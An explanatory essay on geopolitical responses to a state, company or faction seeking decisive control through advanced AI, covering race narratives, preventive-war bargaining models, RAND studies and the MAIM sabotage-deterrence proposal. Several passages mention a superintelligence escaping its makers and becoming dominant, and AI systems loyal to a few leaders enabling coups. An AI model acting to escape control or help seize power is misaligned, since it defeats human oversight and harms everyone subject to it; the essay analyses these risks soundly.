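# How publics, governments and rival states respond when one actor seeks decisive control through advanced AI

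## What is a bid for decisive control, and who has proposed one?

A bid for decisive control through artificial intelligence (AI) is an attempt by one state, alliance, company or group to get so far ahead in AI that nobody else could overturn its lead, or to use AI to take over a country from within. Nobody has succeeded at either. But some well-placed people expect that whoever first builds much more capable AI will have the chance, and a few have urged a particular country or alliance to make sure it gets there first. Most of the discussion concerns the United States and China, because they dominate the development of advanced AI.

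Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than humans at nearly all such tasks. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that it might surpass people by as much as people surpass frogs. Since September 2026 the White House has also used "super intelligence" loosely, for AI in general. Neither term has a clear boundary. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, each used their own definition because their editors imposed none. No one knows when such systems will arrive. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, puts superintelligence three to five years away if models keep improving predictably with more data and computing power. Many leaders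 of AI companies believe they will, but Segal adds that other researchers are more sceptical.

An intelligence explosion is rapid, self-reinforcing progress in which AI systems improve AI systems. Some people think the first actor to go through one would gain a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized that term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where it means a lead in technology and other resources large enough to achieve complete domination of the world. An actor with that lead might choose not to dominate, but other states would still have to live with the possibility that it would.

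### From a lead in AI to power over others

The supposed chain of events begins inside the AI companies. Once AI systems can do much of the work of designing, training and testing their successors, the developer with the best system also has the best AI researcher, and can run as many copies of it as its chips allow. Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, thinks this process has begun. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI as the main reason progress sped up so much around the summer of 2026. Rendall and colleagues quote the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is likely if nobody agrees to slow down.

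People who expect an intelligence explosion care so much about small leads because, at ten times the usual pace, a rival six months behind lacks five years' worth of ordinary progress. But a rival who keeps up the same pace will still have the leader's present technology in six months. So an intelligence explosion does not by itself make a lead permanent, and the leader has to keep widening it or use it while it lasts.

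The economy is one place where a lead might keep widening. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research institute, use the term "decisive economic advantage" for a loop in which a country uses better AI, reinvests the gains in still better AI, and pulls ahead until its followers can no longer catch up. If the loop is weak, the early lead is temporary.

Cyber operations are probably the quickest way to use a lead in AI, since software needs no factory. A state whose systems find flaws in computer networks faster than its rivals can repair them could spy on their laboratories, delay their projects or interfere with their military communications. Weapons would take longer to build. The usual candidates are swarms of autonomous drones, new biological weapons, sensors and analysis good enough to find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, and a missile defence that lets nothing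 through. A state with all of these could threaten others without fearing retaliation. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio says that those who set a superintelligence's goals could come to dominate economically, politically or militarily if "no counter-acting power is in place".

Everything here beyond the early steps is conjecture. OpenAI researchers interviewed senior national security leaders about AI and statecraft, and the central theme was technical uncertainty deep enough to allow "radically different, and often incompatible" pictures of the future.

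### Who might make a bid

Most writers have a state in mind, usually the United States, sometimes with its allies. A state can put an army, a budget and the force of law behind an AI project, but it also has to expect that rival states are watching.

Segal points out that the ability to build new models and the best understanding of their strengths and weaknesses are found mainly in private laboratories, so governments depend on them. But a company is subject to a government's laws and has no soldiers. In a January 2026 essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei called AI companies like his own "the next tier of risk" after authoritarian governments, because they control large data centres, know best how to use the models, and in some cases have daily contact with hundreds of millions of people. According to Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, considers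 the concentration of power in one person or company one of the two major risks of AI, along with losing control of the systems.

A faction inside a state, or one person, could also bid for decisive control. A coup normally needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, but Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how AI systems loyal to a few leaders could replace such people, even in an established democracy.

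The three can overlap. A national AGI project would probably have a company at its core, and a faction might capture the project from inside. A state has to get past other states, a company its own government, and a faction its fellow citizens and colleagues. Some people in AI safety have also discussed a bid with a narrower purpose, called a pivotal act, which is a single large action meant to stop anyone from building dangerous AI afterwards.

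### Aschenbrenner, the Commission and Amodei

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the boldest of the well-known cases for such a bid in *Situational Awareness*, an essay series of June 2024 with a chapter called "The free world must prevail". He expected superintelligence to compress decades of military research into a few years. He compared the result to the Gulf War of 1991, when a technological lead of a few decades let the American-led coalition crush a large Iraqi army, and thought a lead in superintelligence might overcome even nuclear deterrents. On this view, someone will hold the advantage, and the only open question is who. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts his warning that the Chinese Communist Party would recognise the importance of AGI, his claim that "the free world's very survival is at stake", and his call for a trillion-dollar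 programme of computing and energy construction to stay ahead.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that the government set up "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Manhattan Project was the secret wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, so the comparison suggests a military purpose as well as large spending. Still, the recommendation is to acquire a capability, and it doesn't specify what the United States would do to others once it had it. Two months later the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, used language closer to supremacy. SCSP (2025) called for counter-proliferation measures and international cooperation that would protect AGI technology while "maintaining U.S. dominance in this domain". Dominance in a technology is less than dominance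 over other countries, although the distinction may not reassure readers in Beijing.

Amodei's position has changed. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* set out an "entente strategy", which he credited to a draft from RAND. In Transformer's summary, allied countries would scale up AI quickly while keeping key chips from their rivals. They would then offer authoritarian states a choice between becoming liberal democracies and sharing in the economic benefits, or facing a superior military equipped with AI. In January 2026, according to The Decoder, he still favoured using AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", but he mainly demanded that democracies not use it in ways that make them more like their adversaries. In a 2026 policy paper, Anthropic argued for a democratic lead because of what the Communist Party might do if it led instead. Repression has always needed human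 enforcers, Anthropic argued, and AI could remove that limit.

By September 2026 Amodei was arguing for slower AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposes three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have; companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress; and democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step immediately. He thinks an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the danger of things going seriously wrong. He also wants the United States to keep its lead, which limits how much it can slow down. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) interprets him as saying that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead of projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party. Amodei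 writes that if those projects pulled ahead, they would be "in a position to militarily dominate democracies", for example with drones.

The proposals ask for different things. Aschenbrenner and, in 2024, Amodei wanted democracies to hold overwhelming superiority, and the entente would have used it to change how other countries govern themselves. That is a bid for decisive control, whatever its purpose. The Commission wanted the United States to race to AGI. In 2026, Amodei wants a lead that serves as a margin, and democracies would use part of it for safety.

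The last position may not stay distinct from the others. Amodei fears a Chinese lead because he thinks a lead in AI could bring military domination. If he is right, an American lead could bring it too, and China has the same reason to fear it. For as long as the race lasted, a country trying to keep its lead would then have to act much like one seeking dominance, and a rival would have only the leader's word about which it intended.

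### Would a lead decide anything?

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, gives the most detailed reasons for doubt in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues. He argues that nuclear weapons affect world politics less because of their size than because a state can use them on an enemy's population without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear force makes it quite secure against invasion. America's huge advantage in warheads and other forces has given Washington no noticeable power to make the regime change its behaviour. If superiority on that scale gives so little leverage over a small nuclear state, greater superiority from AGI should not give much over a large one.

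AGI could undermine nuclear deterrence in two ways: by making possible a first strike that destroys all of the other side's nuclear weapons, or by providing an almost perfect defence. Fearon doubts both. A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, road-mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at nearly the same moment. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right without a realistic test beforehand, so he does not see how even a very capable system could calculate the odds reliably. The defender could also add decoys and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. A state that feared a perfect missile shield could get around it by smuggling small nuclear devices into the other country or hiding them on the seabed. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, appears to be partly a response to American missile defence. Fearon accepts that his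 argument might no longer hold if AGI allowed one side to control the minds of the other side's leaders, though he is not sure that nuclear weapons would then be among the biggest problems.

This seems to me-too much of the world to be a complete answer.

[Correction: the one-line paragraph above is a drafting slip and should be deleted. The text continues here.]

However, Fearon's argument applies only to states whose nuclear forces could survive a first strike, and most states have no nuclear weapons. It also covers only invasion and forcible overthrow. Fearon expects AGI to do the most harm by putting weapons of mass destruction and tools of mass subversion within reach of small groups.

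A lead might also be lost to theft. A trained model is a file, and a thief who copies it gets the result without paying for the research. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. But a stolen model still needs chips to run on. According to Council on Foreign Relations figures for May 2025, the United States had about 75 percent of the world's AI chip cluster performance and China had 15 percent. A theft could therefore close the gap in models immediately but leave most of the gap in how much work those models do.

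Turning ideas into equipment also takes time. Fearon writes that even if AGI has brilliant ideas for drone swarms, someone still has to build the factories, settle many small questions of production, and teach a military to use the drones. Bauschard, who writes on AI and education, makes the same point against Amodei by asking "Lead in what?" One country might have the best model while another has more robots at work, and the company that is ahead in September may be behind in October. In Bauschard's view, a lead matters when it lets one side do something specific that the other cannot counter, at scale and for long enough. Superintelligence might speed up production as well as invention, but any delay gives others time to copy, arm, bargain or attack.

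The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, tried to put gains and losses into one framework in *Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026. CNAS argues that AGI does not automatically bring dominance. It affects a country's power through economic growth and productive capacity, influence over the information environment, new military capabilities, misalignment or loss of control, and the political effects that follow at home and abroad. Several of these can work against the leader. Rendall and colleagues take loss of control furthest, arguing that a superintelligence that escaped its makers might itself become dominant, in which case the state that won the race would lose along with everyone else.

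### Who tells the story of a race

*When the Chips Are Down* (April 2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues, traces how technology companies and investors promoted the idea that America is in an AI race with China. One of the four described the findings in Transformer. The idea took hold in 2017, when China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. A year later Mark Zuckerberg, questioned by senators after a scandal over Facebook users' data, warned that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. Defence contractors used the same warning to ask for a larger military AI budget. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was outspending the United States on AI three to one. Scale AI received a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. In January 2025 Wang took out a full-page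 ad in *The Washington Post* telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War."

Under President Biden, the story of a race merged with expectations about AGI. Transformer describes three ideas that became popular in Washington after ChatGPT's release: AGI was close, it would arrive suddenly, and the first to reach it would gain a decisive strategic advantage. American policy came to centre on denying China advanced chips. President Trump kept the story of a race and used it to argue for less regulation.

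Many of those who tell the story profit from it. Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund shortly after his essay, and it now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion, invested mainly in energy, chips and data centres. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Amodei's company is winning the race he describes and is preparing to sell shares to the public. The story may still be true, since a firm can profit from a true warning, and Transformer accepts that some of the story's advocates are sincere. But American officials formed their picture of the race partly from people who stood to profit from it, and that picture may misrepresent what China is trying to do.

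The belief that AI could give one actor decisive control can have consequences even if it is wrong. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, distinguishes strategic reality from leaders' beliefs about it and holds that stability depends on the beliefs. Even if a disarming strike is technically infeasible, as Fearon thinks, a government that fears one may attack to prevent it. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise attribute an all-out race to the expectation that the first mover would gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Such expectations about AI are hard to correct because inspectors cannot count capabilities as they count missiles, and tests of capabilities are often wrong. A rival government deciding how to respond to an American project cannot find out in advance whether Aschenbrenner or Fearon is right. It has to act on an estimate, and its evidence includes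 the public promises of American companies and presidents to win.

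## Would a rival state attack to stop it?

As far as anyone outside governments knows, no state has attacked another to stop it from building advanced AI. Iran did strike Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the Emirates in March 2026, during its conflict with the United States, but that war was not about AGI. An attack meant to stop a bid for decisive control would be preventive, meaning that a state uses force now because it expects to be much weaker later. A pre-emptive attack responds to an attack that the state believes is about to happen. *Striking First* (Mueller, Castillo and colleagues, 2006) examined both kinds for the US Air Force. A half-trained model poses no immediate threat, so the attacker would be starting a war because of a danger it only predicts.

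### Why a generous offer may not be enough

James Fearon, who doubts that AGI would undo nuclear deterrence, also wrote the standard account of preventive war, "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995). The article begins with the puzzle of why states fight at all. War is costly, so there should nearly always be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. If two states are equally likely to win, and fighting would cost each of them a tenth of the value of what they are fighting over, both do better with any split that gives each more than 40 percent.

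Fearon gave three reasons why rational governments might fight anyway. They may know things about their own strength that the other side doesn't, and have reason to bluff. They may be disputing something that can't be divided, though he thought this less important in practice. Or they may face a commitment problem, where a bargain fails because one side can't credibly promise not to exploit its future strength.

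Preventive war is the usual example of a commitment problem. A rising state wants to avoid a war while it is still weak, so it promises to be generous later. Once it is strong, it has reason to reopen the deal, and no court or police force can hold it to its promise. The declining state knows this in advance. Robert Powell argued in "War as a Commitment Problem" (2006) that disputes over indivisible things are also commitment problems, and that these problems arise when power shifts far and fast. The rising state can only compensate the declining state with what it has now. If the declining state stands to lose more than that, no offer is large enough.

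In this example with invented numbers, two states divide a prize worth 1 each year, and each values next year's prize at 0.9 of this year's. One of them leads in AI. Its rival would win a war with probability 0.5 if it attacked now, but 0.2 if it waited a year. The winner keeps the whole prize from then on, and war reduces the rival's payoff by 0.1 a year.

An income of 1 a year forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so war now is worth (0.5 − 0.1)/0.1 = 4 to the rival. War next year would be worth only (0.2 − 0.1)/0.1 = 1, and from then on the leader never needs to offer the rival more than that. This year the leader can offer at most the whole prize, worth 1. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 to the rival, which is less than 4, so the rival attacks even when the leader offers it the whole prize this year.

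If the cost of war rises to 0.45 a year, war now is worth (0.5 − 0.45)/0.1 = 0.5 to the rival. The rival does not attack, because this year's peace is worth 1, even though war next year would be worse than nothing and the leader could then take the entire prize unopposed. With these numbers, the rival attacks only if war costs less than 0.4 a year.

The rival may also doubt that the shift will happen. In this case the cost is again 0.1, and the rival gives the shift a probability q. If the shift doesn't happen next year, it never will, and the rival keeps a bargaining position worth 4. Peace is then worth 1 + 0.9 × [q × 1 + (1 − q) × 4], or 4.6 − 2.7q. That is less than 4, the value of attacking, when q is above about 0.22. So a government could attack even if it thought the leader's project would probably fail.

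| Cost of war per year | Value of war now | Best peace if the shift is certain | Rival attacks if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 1.9 | 0.22 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 1 | 0.44 |
| 0.45 | 0.5 | 1 | never |

All this assumes that the rival can do no worse than get nothing, but its leaders may fear something worse, such as occupation or the end of their regime. If losing, with or without a war, left the rival with −1 a year instead of zero, a rival that was sure of the shift would attack at any cost up to 0.8, twice the earlier limit.

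These numbers show that a government's decision could depend on separate judgements about how large the shift in power would be, how likely it is, how soon it would come, how much harm a war would do, and what the leading state would do with its strength. They are not estimates for the United States or China.

### The RAND study of preventive attack

Burdette and Demelash (2025) applied this kind of reasoning to AGI in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which RAND published as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. They assume rapid progress towards AGI and focus on the politics. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, discussed the paper at length in his newsletter.

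Of the study's four variables, the expected shift in the balance of power gets the most attention. Clark (2025) reports in *Import AI 430* that an attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first mover's advantage to last. Clark adds that if AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a state that is behind may feel it has time to catch up.

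Whether a rival attacks also depends on how well the different preventive strategies would work, which depends on how AGI is built. If it takes enormous computing power in one place, a few data centres become targets whose loss would be a serious setback. Burdette and Demelash therefore suggest dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, so that no small number of sites is essential.

They consider the harms of each strategy separately. The greatest would be a general war, since a state that attacked to avoid ruin might cause it. In their account, leaders might risk using force if they thought they could avoid such a war.

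The remaining variable is how inevitable conflict with the rival seems. Conflict here includes armed attack and excessive demands that a stronger rival backs with threats. This variable corresponds to the darker version of the example above, in which the loser loses more than the prize. In the extreme case Burdette and Demelash describe, leaders expect to be at the mercy of enemies committed to destroying them.

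Burdette and Demelash work through three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They find that a state with a monopoly on AGI is more likely to launch a preventive attack to preserve it than a rival is to launch one to prevent it.

The bargaining model suggests why this might be true, though it is surprising if one pictures the attacker as a desperate laggard. A state that already has AGI may expect to win a war more easily, and it has seen what AGI can do, whereas a state trying to prevent a monopoly has to imagine it. Suppose the monopolist would win with probability 0.9 today and 0.5 once the other side has caught up, at the original cost of 0.1. War now is worth 8 to the monopolist, and peace at most 4.6. That gap is wider than the rival's in the first example.

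In the American debate, one analyst, Stokes, wrote that in certain circumstances Washington should consider military strikes on the data centres that train and run a Chinese AGI system, possibly before China has finished developing it. He noted that government agencies would have to decide which facilities to attack and with which weapons, and weigh the risk of a general war. Officials in Beijing who read such proposals could reasonably conclude that both falling behind in AI and catching up would expose China to attack.

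In the RAND study, whether a rival attacks depends heavily on what its leaders believe. Clark thinks this creates a dilemma for people who advise governments, because explaining how powerful AGI could be may make an attack more likely, while keeping quiet leaves governments unprepared. He considers the choice unsettled, though he notes that most people would immediately call it crazy to keep policymakers uninformed.

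It is probably too late for silence anyway. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump declaring that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But his administration has also allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be a strange choice if it expected the winner to dominate the loser. Rivals therefore have conflicting evidence about what Washington believes.

Uncertainty about AGI could make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, but it could also discourage leaders from running great risks while the danger is unclear, according to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, which draws on past power shifts and the spread of nuclear weapons. The table above shows both effects. A modest suspicion is enough to justify war if a government expects to lose little by it, but a government that expects heavy losses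 needs to be fairly sure.

### Would anyone go to war over something they cannot see?

Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, accept that states have fought preventive wars when they feared a rival would gain a decisive advantage, but give several reasons to doubt that this would happen over AI. Superintelligence is still a theoretical possibility, and policymakers with no experience of it are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. A state might also be unable to eliminate a rival's AI programme. Finally, the two leading countries both have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something ostensibly harmless.

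Disbelief in superintelligence is the least durable of these reasons, because opinions in governments can change quickly. But a government that thinks superintelligence is science fiction has no reason to race for it or to bomb anyone else's project. Rendall and colleagues see little sign, at least in public, that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. If that reflects what its leaders think, a preventive attack is unlikely for now. If they change their minds, they may already be well behind by then.

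Rendall and colleagues think an attack could become more likely if the other side's leading AIs were evidently going through an intelligence explosion. States might then risk nuclear war rather than accept a rival's decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The comparison is useful but limited. President Kennedy had photographs of the missile sites, whereas an intelligence explosion would take place inside computers and could not be photographed from the air. Kennedy also chose a naval blockade over the air strike that some of his advisers wanted.

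A rival would attack in response to such an explosion only if it noticed it, believed what it saw, and still had time to act. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, argues that China would probably have time to notice and respond if AI took months or years to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. An unexpected jump, perhaps from a large breakthrough in algorithms, could catch China unawares, but IAPS thinks such a jump would be surprising given how steady progress has been.

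The leader's progress can be hard to notice, because a company might keep its best systems for its own research, and rivals could learn little about them from the models it sells. This adds Fearon's problem of private information to the commitment problem. The leader has a reason to hide its progress from a rival that might attack, and a rival that knows this has less reason to trust reassuring evidence. Rendall and colleagues add that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that secret cyberattacks had already compromised its systems. Both sides might then expect to win.

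### Nuclear retaliation

Nuclear weapons affect the calculation more than anything else. Suppose a nuclear war would cause the attacker a loss of ten times the prize every year. In the first example, where attacking is no longer worthwhile once the expected loss reaches 0.4, a 3 percent chance of nuclear war is enough to deter an attack. If the rival's leaders fear occupation or worse, deterring them takes a chance of about 7 percent. A strike on data centres in the American or Chinese heartland would surely carry a risk of roughly that size, although nobody can measure it.

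A state with a secure nuclear force also has less to fear from the shift itself, because it can still threaten terrible damage after falling behind in AI. IAPS and Fearon both think even superintelligence would struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence. An attempt to destroy every weapon by some speculative method, such as miniature attack drones, would have to succeed before the other side realised what was happening.

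But this reassurance is weakest for China, which needs it most. If Chinese leaders believed that an American AI project could soon find their submarines and mobile launchers, they would expect to lose the ability to retaliate that made waiting tolerable. Rendall and colleagues worry that weaker states might hand launch decisions to machines, citing the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent.

### Taiwan, and what a strike would achieve

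A large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which China claims. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would worsen the existing tension and make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to escalate into war. They don't claim that China would invade to stop an American AI project, but a government already considering a blockade or an invasion might count the damage to American AI as a further benefit.

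Attacking Taiwan would be a slow way for China to stop a US bid for decisive control. Losing Taiwan's factories would cut off new chips but leave existing ones running, and the United States already has most of the world's AI computing power. The loss could halt an intelligence explosion that depended on a constantly growing supply of chips, but if better software on existing machines were enough, China would have started an enormously damaging war without stopping the bid.

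Strikes on data centres raise a similar doubt, because the owner of a trained model can keep copies elsewhere. Bombing would destroy chips, buildings and power supplies, which take time to replace, but not what the researchers had learned. In the example's terms, a raid lowers q by an unknown amount, whereas the war in the theoretical model settles the matter permanently.

The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor pushed Iraq on to a slower technical route, but also led it to start a secret nuclear weapons programme. An AI project that survived a strike might likewise gain soldiers, secrecy and a larger budget. Its government would also have much stronger evidence that the attacker was an enemy.

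Sabotage would be a smaller step than bombing, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base their proposal for mutual assured AI malfunction on the threat of it. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) instead want the United States to make its AI ecosystem more resilient, so that an attack would disrupt its progress less. They take the idea from the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War.

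The analogy is imperfect because an AI project that can survive an attack keeps improving, so the rival still fears it, whereas a missile force can survive and retaliate without growing stronger. Resilience also takes years to build. A rival that saw the leader dispersing and hardening its data centres might conclude that it was about to lose its last chance to strike, which is the commitment problem again.

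### What models and games show

Researchers have no cases to study, so they have used mathematical models and role-play. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (June 2026) treats the United States and China as two players choosing between cooperation and sabotage. In the simplest version, a Prisoner's Dilemma, each country does better by choosing sabotage, whatever the other chooses. The equilibrium is therefore mutual sabotage, even though mutual cooperation would leave both better off and produce the most economic growth.

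The model then adds "wonder weapons" that might come with AGI, repeated play, and the option of a pre-emptive strike. Each makes competition and instability worse. Repeated play can often sustain cooperation because players can punish cheating in later rounds, but that works less well if one player might win so decisively that there is no later round. These results follow from the payoffs the model assumes, and it cannot show that the American and Chinese governments have those payoffs.

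RAND has also run exercises, called Day After AGI, in which players act as members of the US Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that handles national security questions for the president. RAND ran the Two Moonshots scenario four times. In that scenario, an American company asks for government help, and the players have to consider what happens if China reaches AGI first.

According to RAND's *Infinite Potential*, published in October 2025, the players often wanted to help American companies go faster through capital investment and looser energy regulations. They also looked for ways to give the companies proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. They disagreed about how a Chinese lead would endanger the United States. They wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether AGI gave a durable first-mover advantage, and those who thought it did favoured a more aggressive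 response.

That fits Burdette and Demelash's finding about beliefs, and it comes from people arguing with each other instead of from a framework. But the exercise ran one scenario only four times, and everyone played an American official, so it offers little evidence about what Beijing would do if the positions were reversed.

Intelligence Rising is a broader role-play game in which teams act as governments and AI companies, investing in research and making political decisions while facilitators work out the consequences. In 2024, Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues reported on 43 games played over four years, drawing on the facilitators' experience. Races between the teams were destabilising. International agreements emerged repeatedly but often came under strain, and cybersecurity and unexpected crises could change the course of a game. The number of games is respectable, but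 the findings rest on facilitators' impressions rather than a controlled comparison, and the same people designed the game and interpreted it.

One tabletop exercise based on the AI Futures Project's scenarios made the unusual assumption that China's government was highly competent and considered both human extinction and American dominance through AI unacceptable. Other players had AI companies, Europe and the AI safety community act roughly as they expected them to in reality, and the AI player drew its goals from a range that included aligned and misaligned ones. One participant thought afterwards that China could have been bolder. He suggested pressing harder for a deal early on, which is an option for a weaker state besides attacking or submitting.

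Many other war games concern AI weapons in a crisis rather than a bid for control. In one US-China game, a carrier strike group faces Chinese maritime militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait, and players recommend rules of engagement. Its designers used it to compare human players with language models. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, complained in *Algorithmic Stability* that researchers had hardly tested the common claims about AI and instability beyond the literature.

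Role-play is good at revealing options that planners have overlooked and showing what information players ask for before they act. If researchers ran the same scenario many times and changed one assumption, such as whether nuclear forces remain secure, they could also learn whether it affects players' choices. They could not infer the probability of a real attack from the results, because players know that nobody will die if they make a mistake. Designers have also usually decided beforehand whether AGI will bring dominance, and the response in these exercises often depends on that assumption.

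## Can the threat of sabotage deter a bid?

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper they later revised, that states could prevent a bid for decisive control by threatening to sabotage it. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang was then at Scale AI.

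The idea of attacking data centres predates MAIM. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called in TIME for an international moratorium whose members would "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He wanted force to back up an agreement, whereas MAIM, in its simplest form, is supposed to work between rivals without one.

### Why each side would hold back

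The argument starts from a state's fear that a rival with superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to the conquistadors' advantage over the Aztecs. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia, which is another instance of the commitment problem.

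This fear makes sense only if the gap between the two sides is large. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* (April 2025), doubted that the gap would be large. They estimated that China was about six months behind the United States, thought it could very likely steal an American model, and expected nuclear states to keep a working deterrent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), suggest that AI at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15, but perhaps not a rival only slightly behind. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that fully autonomous AI research, which they call an "intelligence recursion", could turn a small gap into an enormous one.

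If a rival lost control of a superintelligence, the system could threaten everyone, including the rival's allies. A worried state therefore has a reason to stop the project whether or not it expects the rival to keep control. Leaders who dismiss the risk of losing control fear only domination by the rival, but those who take it seriously also have a reason to restrain their own project.

Hendrycks and colleagues also think AI projects are easy to disrupt. Training the best models takes hardware worth billions of dollars, in data centres so large and hot that their owners can't easily put them underground. Most AI companies have weak security. The supply chains for the best chips are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that fixing all this would take much time and effort, which a company or country in a race would rather spend getting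 ahead.

If all this is true and both sides know it, a state that races for superintelligence should expect to lose its project to sabotage before finishing it, so it would do better to slow down or negotiate. In the version Wildeford and Delaney analyse, the United States would give up some AI development to avoid a war with China.

A state carrying out the threat would probably begin with espionage, which states conduct anyway, and then covertly interfere with the training of models. More serious steps include open cyberattacks, physical sabotage of data centres or their power supply, and missile strikes. The state could go further still and attack assets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine states escalating gradually, so that the target has several chances to back down.

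### A prediction and a recommendation

Hendrycks and colleagues predict that states will behave this way whether or not anyone advises it, and wrote in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* that they expect MAIM to "become the default regime". They also recommend that governments make MAIM more stable by telling each other what would provoke sabotage, allowing inspections, and not hardening their data centres in ways that look like an escalation. A reader could accept either the prediction or the recommendation without accepting the other.

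Wildeford and Delaney complained that the paper blurred prediction and policy and assessed only the prediction. Commenting under their article, a defender of the paper conceded that it could have been clearer. In his view, states can already cripple each other's AI projects and have reasons to do so, and the policy is to preserve that vulnerability as the technology changes.

Little public evidence so far supports the prediction that states will sabotage a rival's bid or threaten to. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, asks why nobody has seen sabotage or threats of it, apart from export controls. Mazarr's later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, says that neither Washington nor Beijing seems to expect the sort of sudden defeat that would provoke an attack. Defenders of the prediction can reply that nobody has come close enough to superintelligence,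 and that governments don't announce covert sabotage. Both replies are reasonable, but they mean that nobody can test the prediction until a crisis arrives.

Hendrycks and colleagues named MAIM after mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after a surprise attack. Critics objected that AI lacks most of what makes that situation stable. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that they meant the parallel as a teaching aid, and that MAIM relies on pre-emption and is more like the American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. (Strictly, most such attacks would be preventive.) Mazarr sees that difference as the problem, because MAIM would make striking first the policy, while neither side in the Cold War could gain by doing so.

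### What would set it off?

No event separates ordinary AI research from a bid for control as clearly as a missile launch marks a nuclear attack. Wildeford, Delaney and Abecassis all worry about "salami slicing", where a country advances in steps so small that none seems to justify an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage would be warranted if a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state were engineering the next generation of AI with full autonomy. Research in which people use AI as an assistant would not meet this threshold. By 2026 that distinction was getting harder to apply. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of self-reinforcing improvement are arguably visible already, given how much AI engineering now relies on coding agents. If AI systems did a third of a company's research one year and half of it the next, there would be no clear point at which the research became autonomous.

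Abecassis thinks this threshold also comes too late. A country with automated researchers might need very little time to develop something decisive, such as a cyberweapon that disables a nuclear arsenal. He would rather set it at the manufacture of advanced chips, or at the concentration of computing power that frontier AI needs. Outsiders can recognise a chip factory more easily than a research method. But both countries already run large data centres for ordinary business, so an early threshold would restrict a lot of harmless activity. Abecassis accepts that it would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

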